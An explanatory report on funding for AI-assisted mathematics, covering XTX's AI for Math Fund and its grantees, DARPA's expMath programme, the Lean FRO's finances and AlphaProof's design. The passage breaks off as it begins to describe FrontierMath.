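# The AI for Math Fund and other funding for AI in mathematics

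## How the AI for Math Fund works and what it pays for

The AI for Math Fund is a grant programme that supports the use of artificial intelligence in mathematics. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that sets up time-limited funds around particular goals, runs the programme. The algorithmic trading firm XTX Markets pays for it and has committed $31.5 million since December 2024. The grants go to researchers at universities and other organisations to build software, datasets and links between existing mathematical tools. Recipients must make the results open to everyone.

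Much of this work takes place inside proof assistants, so it helps to know what these programs do before looking at the grants.

### Proof assistants and checked proofs

A proof assistant is software in which a mathematician writes a proof as code and a computer checks every step. Most AI work on formal mathematics now uses Lean, which is both a proof assistant and a programming language. Here is a very short theorem in Lean:

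```lean
theorem add_swap (x y : Nat) : x + y = y + x := Nat.add_comm x y
```

Everything before the `:=` is the statement: for any natural numbers x and y, x + y equals y + x. The proof follows, and here it just cites a theorem already in Lean's library. When the code compiles, a small core program (the kernel) checks that the proof establishes this statement from definitions, axioms and theorems that have already passed the same check. In *LeanFlow*, Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues (2026) give the same theorem an incorrect one-word proof, `rfl`, which means that the two sides agree by definition alone, and Lean returns an error. The proof needs induction because Lean defines addition by recursion on the second number, so unfolding the definition never turns x + y into y + x.

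The kernel cannot check whether a statement is the one its author intended. If someone leaves out a condition while translating a theorem into Lean, the kernel will still accept a proof of the wrong theorem. Lean also lets writers use the placeholder `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and the statement then compiles with a warning.

Mathematicians call the translation of ordinary mathematics into such a language formalization. Most build on Mathlib, a shared open library of definitions and theorems already proved in Lean, rather than starting from the axioms. In July 2026 it held 133,810 definitions and 281,979 theorems from 772 contributors, according to *Formalization of non-Archimedean functional analysis 1* (2026). As the library grows, its maintainers have more new material to review. In *Growing Mathlib*, Baanen, Ballard and colleagues (2025) describe automatic code checks and triage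 tools that they use to keep the maintainers from being overloaded.

In autoformalization, an AI system does the translating. These systems have advanced quickly, and *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) addresses one of the best-known theorems in topology. Most of the remaining difficulty comes from gaps in Mathlib. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on 341 tasks from 24 advanced sources. Each task included a correct Lean statement and an ordinary written proof, and the model had to write the Lean proof, including any missing definitions and intermediate lemmas. Success depended less on the branch of mathematics than on whether the model could supply this missing material.

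Checked proofs are also useful for training AI. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. A human or another model has to judge an essay, but Lean can score a proof by itself: one point if the proof compiles with no `sorry` and no new axioms, zero otherwise. A score that a program can compute without a human judge is called a verifiable reward. The same check helps after training, when a model searches for a proof. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A basic agent that only alternated between writing proofs and running Lean on them could replicate those successes, though at a higher cost on the hardest problems. Reinforcement learning on proofs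 needs a large supply of correct formal statements to prove, and the fund pays some of its grantees to write them.

### The money and the reasons for it

XTX first committed $9.2 million in December 2024. After the fund received 280 submissions, XTX doubled the money to $18 million, according to UCLA's *AI for Math Fund Awards Raghu Meka*. In a post about the awards, the mathematician Terence Tao, who advises the fund, attributed the increase to the large number of high-quality submissions. Renaissance Philanthropy announced 29 winning projects on 17 September 2025, which works out at about $620,000 per project and roughly one award for every ten submissions.

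A further $13.5 million followed in March 2026, with $10.5 million for a new round of grants and $3 million for micro-grants and other field-building. (Renaissance Philanthropy's press release is dated "March 5, 2025", but this must be a mistake, since the release describes the 2025 winners and invites applications until 30 March 2026.) If second-round grants are about as large as those in the first, $10.5 million would cover about 17 projects. XTX's founder, Alex Gerko, separately gave $10 million in 2025 to related work on Lean and Mathlib.

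In the launch notice, *Announcement AI for Math Fund*, Gerko's stated reason for the fund was to give mathematicians "the tools they need to advance the field". Gerko predicted that AI would transform mathematics next, as it was already transforming other sciences. Tom Kalil, the chief executive of Renaissance Philanthropy, expected the combination of AI and mathematics to advance not only fundamental mathematics but also the reasoning ability of AI systems and the writing of code that a computer can verify. Some readers of the notice objected to the fund because better mathematical AI might speed up AI in general.

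Kalil made the longer case in an essay, *Proof Positive*. Proofs contain errors and are getting longer and harder to check. While researchers at Imperial College London were formalizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, one of them found that a missing symbol had invalidated an argument in a 1965 proof by Norbert Roby, which later work relied on. Kalil also argues that AI proof tools could improve security by checking encryption protocols before attackers exploit them and helping developers write "foolproof, hack-proof code". His case for mathematics is stronger than his case for security, because a proof about a program shows only that the program meets its written specification, and an attacker can still exploit whatever the specification leaves out.

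### How the fund chooses projects

A project must be less likely to happen under business as usual and have the potential to advance the whole field. EPFL's *Advancing Mathematics with AI* (2025), a grantee's announcement, repeats both criteria, along with the fund's explanation that "no one academic or industry lab has the incentive" to do such work. The first criterion is difficult to apply because reviewers have to predict what universities and AI companies would do without the grant. The fund's explanation is probably most convincing for shared infrastructure, because software that connects two free programs, for example, brings an academic few publications and gives a company little to sell.

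Individuals and teams anywhere in the world may apply. According to Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund*, applicants for the 2026 round submitted an abstract by 30 March, the fund was to invite the best of them to write full proposals by early May, and it scheduled its decisions for August. Grants range from $100,000 to $1 million and support 12 to 24 months of work. All code, datasets and research outputs must be open-access, and grantees must post their papers as preprints in public repositories.

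The fund named seven advisers at its launch: Tao, Anima Anandkumar, Jia Deng, Simon Frieder, Mike Frumkin, Albert Q. Jiang and Sean Welleck (Constantin, 2024, *AI for Math Fund announcement*).

The fund also has two smaller schemes, seed grants and summer fellowships. Seed grants of up to $100,000 support early prototypes, datasets, tool experiments and events such as workshops. The fund reviews applications as they arrive. Technion's *Renaissance Foundation*, a notice for the university's researchers, describes the grants as a way to test ideas that could grow into larger projects. Summer fellowships place students in teams that won grants in 2025. According to Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Summer Fellowship*, the 2026 programme had seven places, ran for ten weeks from 15 June to 21 August, and paid a stipend of $20,000 to $30,000.

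Anton Leykin of Georgia Tech, one of the 2025 winners, is connecting Lean to Macaulay2, a program for algebraic computation, so that Lean users can use its algorithms (Georgia Tech's *Anton Leykin Awarded AI for Math Fund Grant* describes the plan). Raghu Meka of UCLA and Pravesh Kothari of Princeton, also 2025 winners, are working on the theory of proof search and want to try machine learning on Sidorenko's conjecture, an open problem in combinatorics.

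### Buzzard's dataset of theorem statements

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial, received a two-year grant to hire four postgraduate researchers. Their job is to write the main theorems of recent research papers in Lean, without the proofs, which machines would then supply. When Imperial announced the grant, Jasutan wrote in *Generous donation to advance AI for mathematics* that existing tools could manage only school-level mathematics. Buzzard told Felix in *Imperial mathematician receives grant to formalise theorems with AI* (2025) that the result would be a "super-hard dataset" for AI. A machine that could produce the Lean proof from the statement alone would also have checked the paper for errors, which would be a step towards a tool for refereeing.

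The first release, AnnalsChallenge, came in August 2026. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) describes it. The team read all 207 papers that this leading journal had published between 2020 and mid-2026, apart from corrections and retractions. They rated each main theorem from 1 to 5 by how hard it would be to state in Lean. A rating of 1 means that Mathlib already has every definition the statement needs, and a rating of 5 means that writing the definitions would be a major research project. Over ten months the team wrote 50 statements by hand. The table gives the team's counts and the number of statements for which outside groups had submitted accepted proofs by 2 October 2026.

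| Difficulty of stating the theorem | Papers | Stated in Lean | Proved in Lean by 2 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 36 | 28 |
| 2 | 37 | 11 | 11 |
| 3 | 56 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 44 | 0 | – |
| 5 | 30 | 0 | – |
| Total | 207 | 50 | 40 |

The dataset went live on a public leaderboard on 17 August, and within seven weeks a system from the company Axiom Math had proved 40 of its 50 theorems. Two other entrants had proved 34 and 33. The entrants differed in computing budget, number of attempts and human help, so this was not a controlled experiment. Even so, the main shortage now seems to be of formal statements, not proofs. Only three of the dataset's statements came from the 130 papers rated 3 to 5, because Mathlib lacks the basic definitions of whole subjects. Browning and colleagues report that theorems in symplectic geometry or about Shimura varieties are often essentially impossible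 even to state. The definitions that the team has added to Mathlib may therefore remain useful for longer than the benchmark. The 50 theorems are also well short of the plan, which Renaissance Philanthropy's *A Dataset of Modern Formalized Theorem Statements* gives as "hundreds" of statements and Felix as at least 100, though the grant has not ended.

After mathematicians with Lean experience had reviewed every statement, the team ran AI models over the files to look for mistakes. For 11 of the 50 papers, the models found errors in the team's own Lean code, which the team fixed before release. For another seven, they found an assumption missing from the published paper, usually a trivial one. For example, one theorem about random polynomials is false as printed for polynomials of degree 2. If careful experts get about a fifth of their statements wrong at first, datasets that people assemble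 faster and check less are likely to contain many incorrect statements, and a model trained on them can be rewarded for proving the wrong thing.

### Linking a number theory database to Mathlib

The L-functions and Modular Forms Database (LMFDB) is an online encyclopedia of number theory, with more than a billion concrete facts about objects such as elliptic curves and number fields. Computing these facts took thousands of processor-years, and hardly any of them has a proof in Lean. David Roe and Andrew Sutherland of MIT, both managing editors of the LMFDB, and Chris Birkbeck of the University of East Anglia won a grant to make the database available from inside Mathlib.

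The team first writes precise Lean definitions of the objects in the LMFDB. A user or an AI agent working in Lean can then search the database and import an entry as an assertion that nobody has formally proved yet. The project takes this approach because formalizing a billion facts one at a time is infeasible. In MIT News' *MIT affiliates win AI for Math grants to accelerate mathematical discovery*, Roe argues that an agent might want to consider far more facts during a search than the finished proof uses. Only the facts used in the proof need formal proofs.

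Sutherland's example is the "3-5 trick", a step in Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It depends on the fact that the curve X₀(15) has only finitely many rational points, none of which corresponds to a semistable elliptic curve, the type Wiles was studying. Computer algebra systems confirm this easily, but proving it with pencil and paper is unrealistic, and formalizing it may not be easy either. With the bridge in place, a mathematician could use the fact now and prove it in Lean later. Any theorem that relies on such an entry is conditional until someone proves the entry, but Lean can list the unproved assumptions behind a theorem.

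So far the project has produced groundwork. Birkbeck (2025), in *LMFDB*, told other Lean users that the team would begin with definitions for number fields, modular forms and elliptic curves. The project's code, listed as LeanBridge on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, includes instructions for contributors to add a definition to Mathlib and then link it to the matching explanatory entry in the LMFDB. The grant also pays for two workshops, one held in Norwich in summer 2026 and another that MIT's *Bridging the LMFDB and Lean* announces for January 2027. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Scalable Theorem Proving via Mathematical Databases* also promises new Lean commands and a framework that other mathematical databases could use.

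### Translating whole papers at EPFL

The third project, at the Swiss university EPFL, aims to translate an entire mathematical paper into Lean. Its leaders are the number theorist Maryna Viazovska and the computer scientists Viktor Kunčak and Antoine Bosselut. In July 2026 Kunčak's group presented LeanFlow, an open-source system in which a language model writes the mathematics and an ordinary program controls what the model does next.

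LeanFlow first extracts the theorems, labels and references from the paper. A language model then draws up a blueprint, which maps each passage of the paper to the Lean definition or theorem that will represent it, and writes the Lean statements with `sorry` in place of every proof. Before proving starts, a fresh instance of a language model compares the statements with the paper, checks for changed quantifiers, extra assumptions or weakened conclusions, and can send the statements back for redrafting. Once the statements pass, they no longer change. The controlling program gives the model one theorem at a time, records failed attempts and moves on only when Lean accepts the proof. A companion tool, LeanProbe, saves the results of checking the earlier parts of the file, which makes each new check about 9 to 14 times faster.

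Milikić and colleagues tested the system on two short published papers, one about Pythagorean triples and one about a theorem in probability. With Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model, LeanFlow completed both within a limit of 2,000 calls to the model, whereas versions without the one-at-a-time queue ran out of calls. With OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.5, every version finished, and the full system mainly reduced the amount of text the model had to process. One month of a $200 subscription covered all the GPT-5.5 experiments. Two papers are a small sample, but the results suggest that this kind of scaffolding becomes less valuable as models improve. The check on the statements may stay useful for longer, since Lean cannot do it. Its weakness is that LeanFlow leaves it to a single model with no human involved, while Buzzard's team had people review what the models found.

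EPFL lists several other outputs from the project. In April 2026, project members co-wrote a report on formalizing the proof that a particular arrangement of spheres is the densest possible in eight dimensions, a result for which Viazovska won a Fields Medal. People and an AI system called Gauss shared the formalization work. The team has also taught a course on Lean and AI, and in November 2026 it released LeanFlow Web, which lets mathematicians write Lean proofs in a browser with an AI assistant's help.

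### The Langlands Lab

XTX also makes grants outside the fund. In October 2026 it gave £5 million for a new Langlands Lab at Imperial, led by Buzzard, which is more than five times the fund's maximum for one project. The Langlands program is a web of conjectures that connects number theory with analysis. According to Imperial College London's *£5 million grant to establish new laboratory for AI-assisted mathematics at Imperial* (2026), the lab aims to prove new results and verify them in Lean, write papers that make them accessible to other mathematicians, and build free interactive tools for working through difficult proofs. It will also study how AI could change doctoral training. The lab will need much of the groundwork that the fund is already paying for. The LMFDB is organised around the Langlands program, according to Roe's *LMFDB* (2026), and automorphic representations, which are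 central to the subject, are among the things that Buzzard's team found Mathlib could not yet express.

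## Government and nonprofit funding: DARPA's expMath and the Lean FRO

The US Department of Defense also funds AI in mathematics through its research agency, DARPA (the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency). DARPA's Exponentiating Mathematics programme, or expMath, aims to build an AI "co-author" for pure mathematicians. DARPA called for proposals in spring 2025 and chose 13 university-based teams in March 2026. A separate nonprofit, the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), maintains Lean, which both expMath and the AI for Math Fund rely on heavily.

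### What DARPA wants from an AI co-author

DARPA's call for proposals, *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath)* (2025), attributes the slow pace of mathematics to the time it takes to break a problem into lemmas, which are smaller results that together prove the theorem, and then to prove those lemmas. Andrew Wiles, for example, needed more than a year to repair a gap in his original proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. DARPA wants AI to do both jobs and speed up mathematics "by orders of magnitude".

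The theorem that there are infinitely many prime numbers shows what breaking a problem into lemmas involves. The developers of Lean use it as a sample on their website, and they start by proving these smaller facts:

- Every number larger than 1 has a prime factor.
- The product of all the numbers from 1 to n, written n!, is greater than zero.
- Every number from 1 to n divides n!.

For any positive integer n, the number n! + 1 is larger than 1, so it has a prime factor p. If p were n or smaller, it would divide both n! and n! + 1, and therefore their difference, which is 1. No prime divides 1, so p is larger than n. Since there is a prime larger than every n, there are infinitely many primes.

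Each lemma is easy to prove, but it is hard to think of n! + 1 and see which facts about it would be enough for the proof. In research mathematics, the lemmas may also need new definitions, and DARPA wants lemmas general enough to be useful in other problems.

DARPA also wants AI to translate in both directions between ordinary mathematics and a language such as Lean. According to NYU Tandon's *NYU to Participate in Federal Effort to Build AI Collaborator for Mathematics*, an expert needs between a day and several weeks to translate a single page into Lean by hand. Translation back into English lets mathematicians learn from a proof that a machine found. DARPA cares about this because it thinks understanding, "not mere technical correctness, drives mathematics forward".

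### How DARPA measures progress

DARPA divides the teams into builders and evaluators, and no organisation can be both. Builders develop the AI systems and hand over working software about a month before each evaluation. Evaluators test it every six months on problems they choose. DARPA suggests that evaluators take a published paper, delete a lemma, and ask the system to work out what is missing, formalize it, prove it and explain the proof in ordinary language. In the example above, a system might be given everything except the fact that every number larger than 1 has a prime factor.

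The problems come from graduate textbooks and research papers, mainly in partial differential equations, number theory and computational complexity. Evaluators must make sure that the test lemmas are not in the training data, which is difficult because language models train on so much of the published literature.

The programme has a single 36-month phase, and DARPA does not plan to drop weaker teams partway through. The target is for builders' systems to correctly predict and prove lemmas in 90% of the evaluation problems, and to do so 100 times faster than a graduate student working through the same solutions by hand.

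The speed target requires experiments on people. DARPA's *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) asks for human subjects who are at least graduate students in mathematics, and for this work to begin within a year if possible. *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (2026) describes one way to time them. Participants formalized problems for one week without any tools and for another week with AI, in random order. They filmed themselves working, and the researchers totaled the time spent on each problem and marked each answer right or wrong. That study compares people with and without AI, whereas DARPA wants to compare an AI system working alone with a person working alone.

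These targets are narrower than the programme's goal. The graduate student is reproducing a known solution, so a 100-fold speedup on this test would not mean that mathematics advances 100 times faster. DARPA also told applicants that evaluations would focus on fully automated systems and that it was not studying how mathematicians and AI work together, which is in tension with the idea of a co-author. A system could meet both targets and still be frustrating to collaborate with.

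One of the funded projects comes closer to testing the actual goal. Researchers at UC Irvine and the University of Southern California will hold four-day workshops for about 20 mathematicians twice a year for three years, and observe small teams using AI on unsolved problems. UC Irvine News' *UC Irvine, USC receive $2.6 million DARPA grant for AI* describes the plan. The release is dated May 2025, but this must be a mistake, since UCI Mathematics (2026) announced the award in May 2026. Scoring the results will be difficult because four days may produce no proof, and the team will have to decide how much credit to give a promising partial result.

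### The contracts and the first results

UCLA has the largest expMath contract with a published value, at $5 million over three years. The computer scientist Wei Wang leads the team, which includes Terence Tao. The team will build an open-source system that breaks theorems into lemmas, suggests proof strategies and translates between English and formal proofs, according to UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Team Awarded $5 Million DARPA Contract to Develop AI for Math* (2026). HigherGov's *HR001126CE054* (2026), a record of the contract, lists a maximum value of $5,046,736 and an end date of 18 March 2029. DARPA had committed about $443,000 of that amount when the contract began.

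The University of Maryland and MIT have $2.6 million to record how experts reason, including their failed attempts, and train AI on the records (University of Maryland, *UMD to Lead DARPA-Funded Effort to Accelerate Mathematical Discovery With AI*). Together with the UC Irvine award, these contracts come to $10.2 million for three teams. If the other ten teams receive similar amounts, expMath will cost about $44 million, compared with the $31.5 million that XTX has committed to the AI for Math Fund. This rough estimate may be too high, because universities may be more likely to publicise large awards.

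The same researchers often receive money from several funders, which makes it hard to tell what any one funder made possible. In April 2026 the Laude Institute, a nonprofit that supports academic AI research, gave $250,000 to a UCLA team led by Amit Sahai to develop an AI system that asks its own mathematical questions. Five of the team's six members, including Tao, are also on UCLA's expMath team, and the sixth, Raghu Meka, has a grant from the AI for Math Fund. According to UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Computer Scientists, Mathematician Terence Tao Awarded Laude Moonshots Grant* (2026), Laude chose eight teams from 125 proposals for these six-month seed grants, and one winner will receive $10 million after a final round in October.

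NYU's team has produced the most detailed early result. *Lea* (Patel, Arturi et al., 2026) presents an open-source system that lets a mathematician step in while an AI agent is writing a Lean proof, for example to edit the proof or change the strategy. The team tested it on a formula about partitions, the ways of writing a whole number as a sum of positive whole numbers, ignoring order. The number 4 has five partitions: 4, 3+1, 2+2, 2+1+1 and 1+1+1+1.

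The proof represents each partition as rows of dots, with the longest row at the top, and uses the largest square of dots that fits in the top left corner. A square of side s contains s² dots. The dots to its right form a partition with at most s parts, and the dots below it form a partition whose parts are no larger than s. Counting the possibilities for each piece and summing over every s gives a single formula for the number of partitions of every n. A person can follow this from the picture, but Mathlib has no such pictures, so the system had to build the whole argument from more basic definitions.

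The mathematician outlined the proof in ordinary language and sent 28 messages, most of them to approve the system's suggestions. Lea, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then completed the Lean proof. It needed one substantial correction, after a sub-agent proved a trivial restatement of an earlier lemma instead of its target. This is a good demonstration of translation into Lean but weaker evidence on decomposition, because the mathematician supplied the main idea of cutting out the square. Patel and colleagues have not yet compared Lea with other systems.

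Lea has also been useful in ordinary research. *Symmetric Kahane--Salem--Zygmund Inequalities and the Supremum Norm* (2026), a paper in analysis, used it to check several proofs, and its authors then verified the output themselves. *Beyond the Library* (2026), another paper with partial expMath support, is about autoformalizing research mathematics.

A more famous result is less closely connected to expMath. Math, Inc. (2026), the company behind the AI system Gauss, thanked expMath for its support when it released about 200,000 lines of Lean on the densest packings of spheres. But *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gauss completed the eight-dimensional proof in February 2026. DARPA chose its 13 university teams a month later, so their contracts could not have contributed to that proof.

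### Contracts with targets and open calls

DARPA specified the problem and the tests in advance, whereas the AI for Math Fund lets applicants propose their own projects. DARPA also judges proposals partly on their value to national security. Its examples of hard problems that better mathematics might solve include factoring the large numbers used in encryption and building effective quantum computers. DARPA strongly encourages open-source licences but, unlike the fund, does not require them.

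DARPA's approach makes failure easier to see. If a system proves 40% of the lemmas when the target is 90%, its builders cannot easily call it a success. The AI for Math Fund has no common test like this, and it would be difficult to design one for projects as different as a dataset and a student fellowship. But expMath would probably never fund something like the link between Lean and the LMFDB, because the link could help many people prove lemmas without proving any itself.

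Fixed targets can also go out of date. In its call for proposals, DARPA argued that existing AI work was aimed at olympiad problems instead of professional mathematics. By September 2026, Anthropic had announced a Lean formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem and OpenAI had announced progress on ten research-level problems, according to the timeline in Lean FRO's *About*. The university teams can build on the companies' models, as NYU has done, but some of what DARPA asked them to invent may be available commercially before their contracts end.

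### The nonprofit that maintains Lean

Leonardo de Moura created Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. For several years the only other person adding code to it was Sebastian Ullrich, then a student. In July 2023 they founded the Lean FRO under Convergent Research, a nonprofit that sets up focused research organizations (FROs), which are teams funded for a few years to build one piece of scientific infrastructure. The Lean FRO has a five-year mission to make Lean faster, easier to use, better at finding routine proofs automatically, and self-sustaining by the end.

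Academics get little credit for this kind of work, as with the fund's software projects. Companies can pay engineers to do it, but mathematicians might hesitate to build a permanent library in a language that one company controls. De Moura says in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that people began to expect a better product as the community grew, and that "without this money, it would be impossible to run".

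AI has changed the FRO's plans. In its roadmap for September 2026 to February 2027, the FRO switches from yearly to six-month plans because the field is moving fast. It intends to make it routine for users to recheck proofs with several independently written kernels, so that a bug in one kernel is less likely to let a false proof through. It will also speed up Mathlib and release tools that help AI agents work with Lean. Debugging tools are no longer a priority because AI agents are already good at finding bugs. The FRO also runs its own AI projects. In one, Tau Ceti, mathematicians choose the targets, AI agents write the proofs, and AI reviewers decide whether to accept them.

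The National Science Foundation also funds the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics, which helps mathematicians learn to use these tools. The institute opened at Carnegie Mellon University in September 2025, with Jeremy Avigad as director. At its first workshop, specialists in partial differential equations spent a week writing mathematics from their field in Lean with people who already knew the language. Roberts (2026), in *The NSF Mathematics Institutes*, quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying that neither group could have done this alone.

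### Who pays for Lean

The table lists the FRO's main backers. A dash means that there is no published figure or date.

| Backer | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Simons Foundation International | 2023 | $5 million |
| Alfred P. Sloan Foundation | 2023 | $1,967,868 |
| Richard Merkin Foundation | – | – |
| Alex Gerko | July 2025 | $5 million |
| Harmonic | February 2026 | $300,000 |
| Amazon | July 2026 | – |

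Amazon's gift is the largest single donation the FRO has received, so it must be more than $5 million.

Gerko gave $10 million, split equally between the FRO and Mathlib. According to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*, the FRO's $5 million pays for features that make Lean easier to use, including a better connection between formal proofs and ordinary mathematical language. The other $5 million pays for the Mathlib Initiative, which launched in September 2025 and is housed at Renaissance Philanthropy. The Initiative adds more mathematics to the library, along with definitions that are useful for programming.

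This means that Gerko and his company fund the AI for Math Fund, the Mathlib Initiative and a good part of the FRO, with $41.5 million committed between them. One advantage is that the same donor is paying to extend Mathlib, which keeps turning out to lack definitions the fund's grantees need. But if XTX had a few bad years, or Gerko lost interest, the grants and Mathlib could lose funding at the same time. The FRO is less exposed, because Gerko's share of its published donations is about 41%, and below 30% once Amazon's gift is included.

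Companies that depend on Lean have also begun to fund it. Harmonic, whose AI system Aristotle uses Lean to check its answers, calls Lean "the backbone of our mission" in *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO*. Amazon uses Lean to verify parts of its cloud services, including the policy language that limits what customers' AI agents may do. In Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*, Amazon's Byron Cook argues that open development lets users and auditors inspect the tools behind a proof, and that every outside contributor makes Lean more useful to Amazon.

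These gifts complicate the case for philanthropy because they show that companies will sometimes pay for shared infrastructure. But the companies gave later than foundations, which were supporting the FRO in 2023, when Lean's commercial value was much less obvious. The FRO's timeline lists major results in Lean by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind but no donations from them. Because Lean is free, companies can benefit from it without helping to fund it.

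Corporate money could also shift Lean's priorities from mathematics towards software. Both founders now have jobs at companies with an interest in verifying programs. De Moura works at Amazon, and Ullrich (2026) joined the start-up &Truth in October as "Chief Lean Officer" while staying at the FRO. So far there is little sign that this has hurt mathematicians, since current plans include work on both Mathlib and software verification, and mathematicians also benefit from a faster, more reliable Lean. A conflict would become more likely if the FRO had to choose between a feature that Mathlib needs and one that its largest donor needs.

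### When the five years end

The FRO's five years end in mid-2028. It then plans to disband and hand Lean over to a nonprofit foundation, like the ones that support the Linux operating system and the programming language Rust. This was the plan from the start, and the Sloan Foundation's *Convergent Research* (2023) includes it in its description of the original grant.

Rust gives some idea of what to expect. In August 2026 its foundation used donations from Google, Amazon's cloud division, OpenAI and others to fund six maintainers for at least a year (Lorusso and Beránek, 2026, *Announcing our first Maintainers in Residence*). Yet volunteers still do a large share of the work. Beránek (2026) writes in *How to fund Rust contributors* that this leads to burnout and leaves some complex features unfinished for years, even though Rust has many corporate users.

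Lean could have a harder time because it has relied on a small full-time team for its most specialised work, and volunteers may not be able to replace engineers who understand its kernel and compiler. Amazon's promise of long-term support should help, but a new foundation would need enough regular donors to keep those engineers, and it would be looking for donors shortly before the expMath contracts end in 2029.

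## What AI companies build and pay for: AlphaProof, FrontierMath and grants

AI companies have built the strongest systems for proving theorems, often on top of Lean and Mathlib, which others mostly fund. They also fund mathematics outside their own laboratories. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, which became a standard test of mathematical AI. Since late 2025, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to support mathematicians directly.

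### How AlphaProof learned to prove theorems

AlphaProof is a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, by Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, described its design in *Nature* in November 2025. The method comes from AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaProof works on a goal (a statement it still has to prove) instead of a board position. Its moves are tactics, which are Lean commands that either finish a goal or replace it with new ones.

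For the earlier theorem x + y = y + x, one possible tactic is induction on y, which replaces the goal with two others: x + 0 = 0 + x, and if x + n = n + x for some n, then the same holds for n + 1. Lean applies the tactic and returns the new goals, or an error if the tactic can't be applied. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

A neural network proposes tactics for each goal and estimates how far the goal is from a finished proof. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) gives the network's size as 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A tree search then uses the estimates to choose which partial proofs to extend. Only one of the tactics proposed for a goal has to work, but if that tactic splits the goal in two, as induction does, the search has to prove both resulting goals.

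AlphaProof's network first learned from text, code and human-written Lean proofs. Reinforcement learning then required far more problems than anyone had written in Lean, so a version of Google's Gemini model translated about 1 million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof received a reward for each statement it proved or disproved.

Many of the translations were wrong. When Hubert and colleagues tested the translator, about 60% of its first attempts were correct. A mistranslated problem is still a precise statement, and proving it is still good practice, so the errors did less harm than they would in a dataset like Buzzard's, where people want to know whether a particular published theorem is true.

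For the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps training after it receives the problem. A language model writes many variants, such as special cases and generalizations, and AlphaProof trains on them while it continues to attempt the original. This takes a lot of compute because the extra training is tailored to a single problem.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Google DeepMind (2024) reported a silver-medal score, one point below gold. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours each.

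### From a specialised prover to general models

AlphaProof Nexus, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2026, lets a general language model, Gemini, use AlphaProof as a tool. Gemini writes a sketch of a proof in Lean, with `sorry` in place of the steps it cannot yet prove. For each of these steps, AlphaProof returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure, and Gemini revises the sketch. To help the system choose which sketches to develop, other copies of Gemini rank them by how promising they look.

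One of the nine Erdős problems it solved concerns the sums formed by adding a whole number whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and so on) to one whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16 and so on). Mathematicians had asked since 1996 whether these sums make up at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to N for all large N, and the answer is no. In the attempt that Chaudhuri and colleagues describe, AlphaProof proved three of the four steps in Gemini's sketch. Gemini then broke the remaining step into smaller lemmas, which use the fact that some powers of 3 and 4 are close together (243 and 256, for example), and AlphaProof proved them all.

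This is the kind of decomposition DARPA wants, but the system often failed at it. In many unsuccessful attempts, Gemini moved the whole difficulty into one "helper" lemma that slightly reworded the theorem, even when prompted not to. In others, it relied on supposedly published results that did not exist. Neither error could be counted as a success, because Lean still reported a missing proof.

The nine solutions cost a few hundred dollars each. The system also proved 44 of 492 conjectures (9%) from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. Three months later, *OEIS Open* (2026) tested general-purpose models on the same conjectures with a limit of $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30%, GPT-5.5 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. AlphaProof may still have helped, since these models were newer than the one in AlphaProof Nexus, but the comparison suggests that a specialised prover can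 lose its advantage within months. Funders may get more lasting value from libraries, proof checkers and carefully written problem statements, since any new model can use them.

Investors have nevertheless put a lot of money into companies that specialise in formal proof. In autumn 2025 alone, Harmonic raised $120 million and Axiom $64 million, together nearly six times what XTX has committed to the AI for Math Fund. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Harmonic's Aristotle achieved a gold-medal performance on the 2025 Olympiad and that Axiom's prover solved all 12 problems from that year's Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates. The open-source Numina-Lean-Agent also solved all 12.

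The most famous result so far came from a general model. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that he worked with internal versions of Anthropic's Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody could have read that many lines in a day, but Lean checked the proof itself, so people only needed to check that the much shorter statement was the right one.

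### How FrontierMath works

Lean can check a proof, but for a long time most tests of mathematical AI required only a final answer. FrontierMath is the best known of the hard tests of this kind. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, released it in November 2024 because leading models were scoring nearly perfectly on older tests. More than 60 mathematicians helped write unpublished problems for it, so that models could not have seen the solutions in training.

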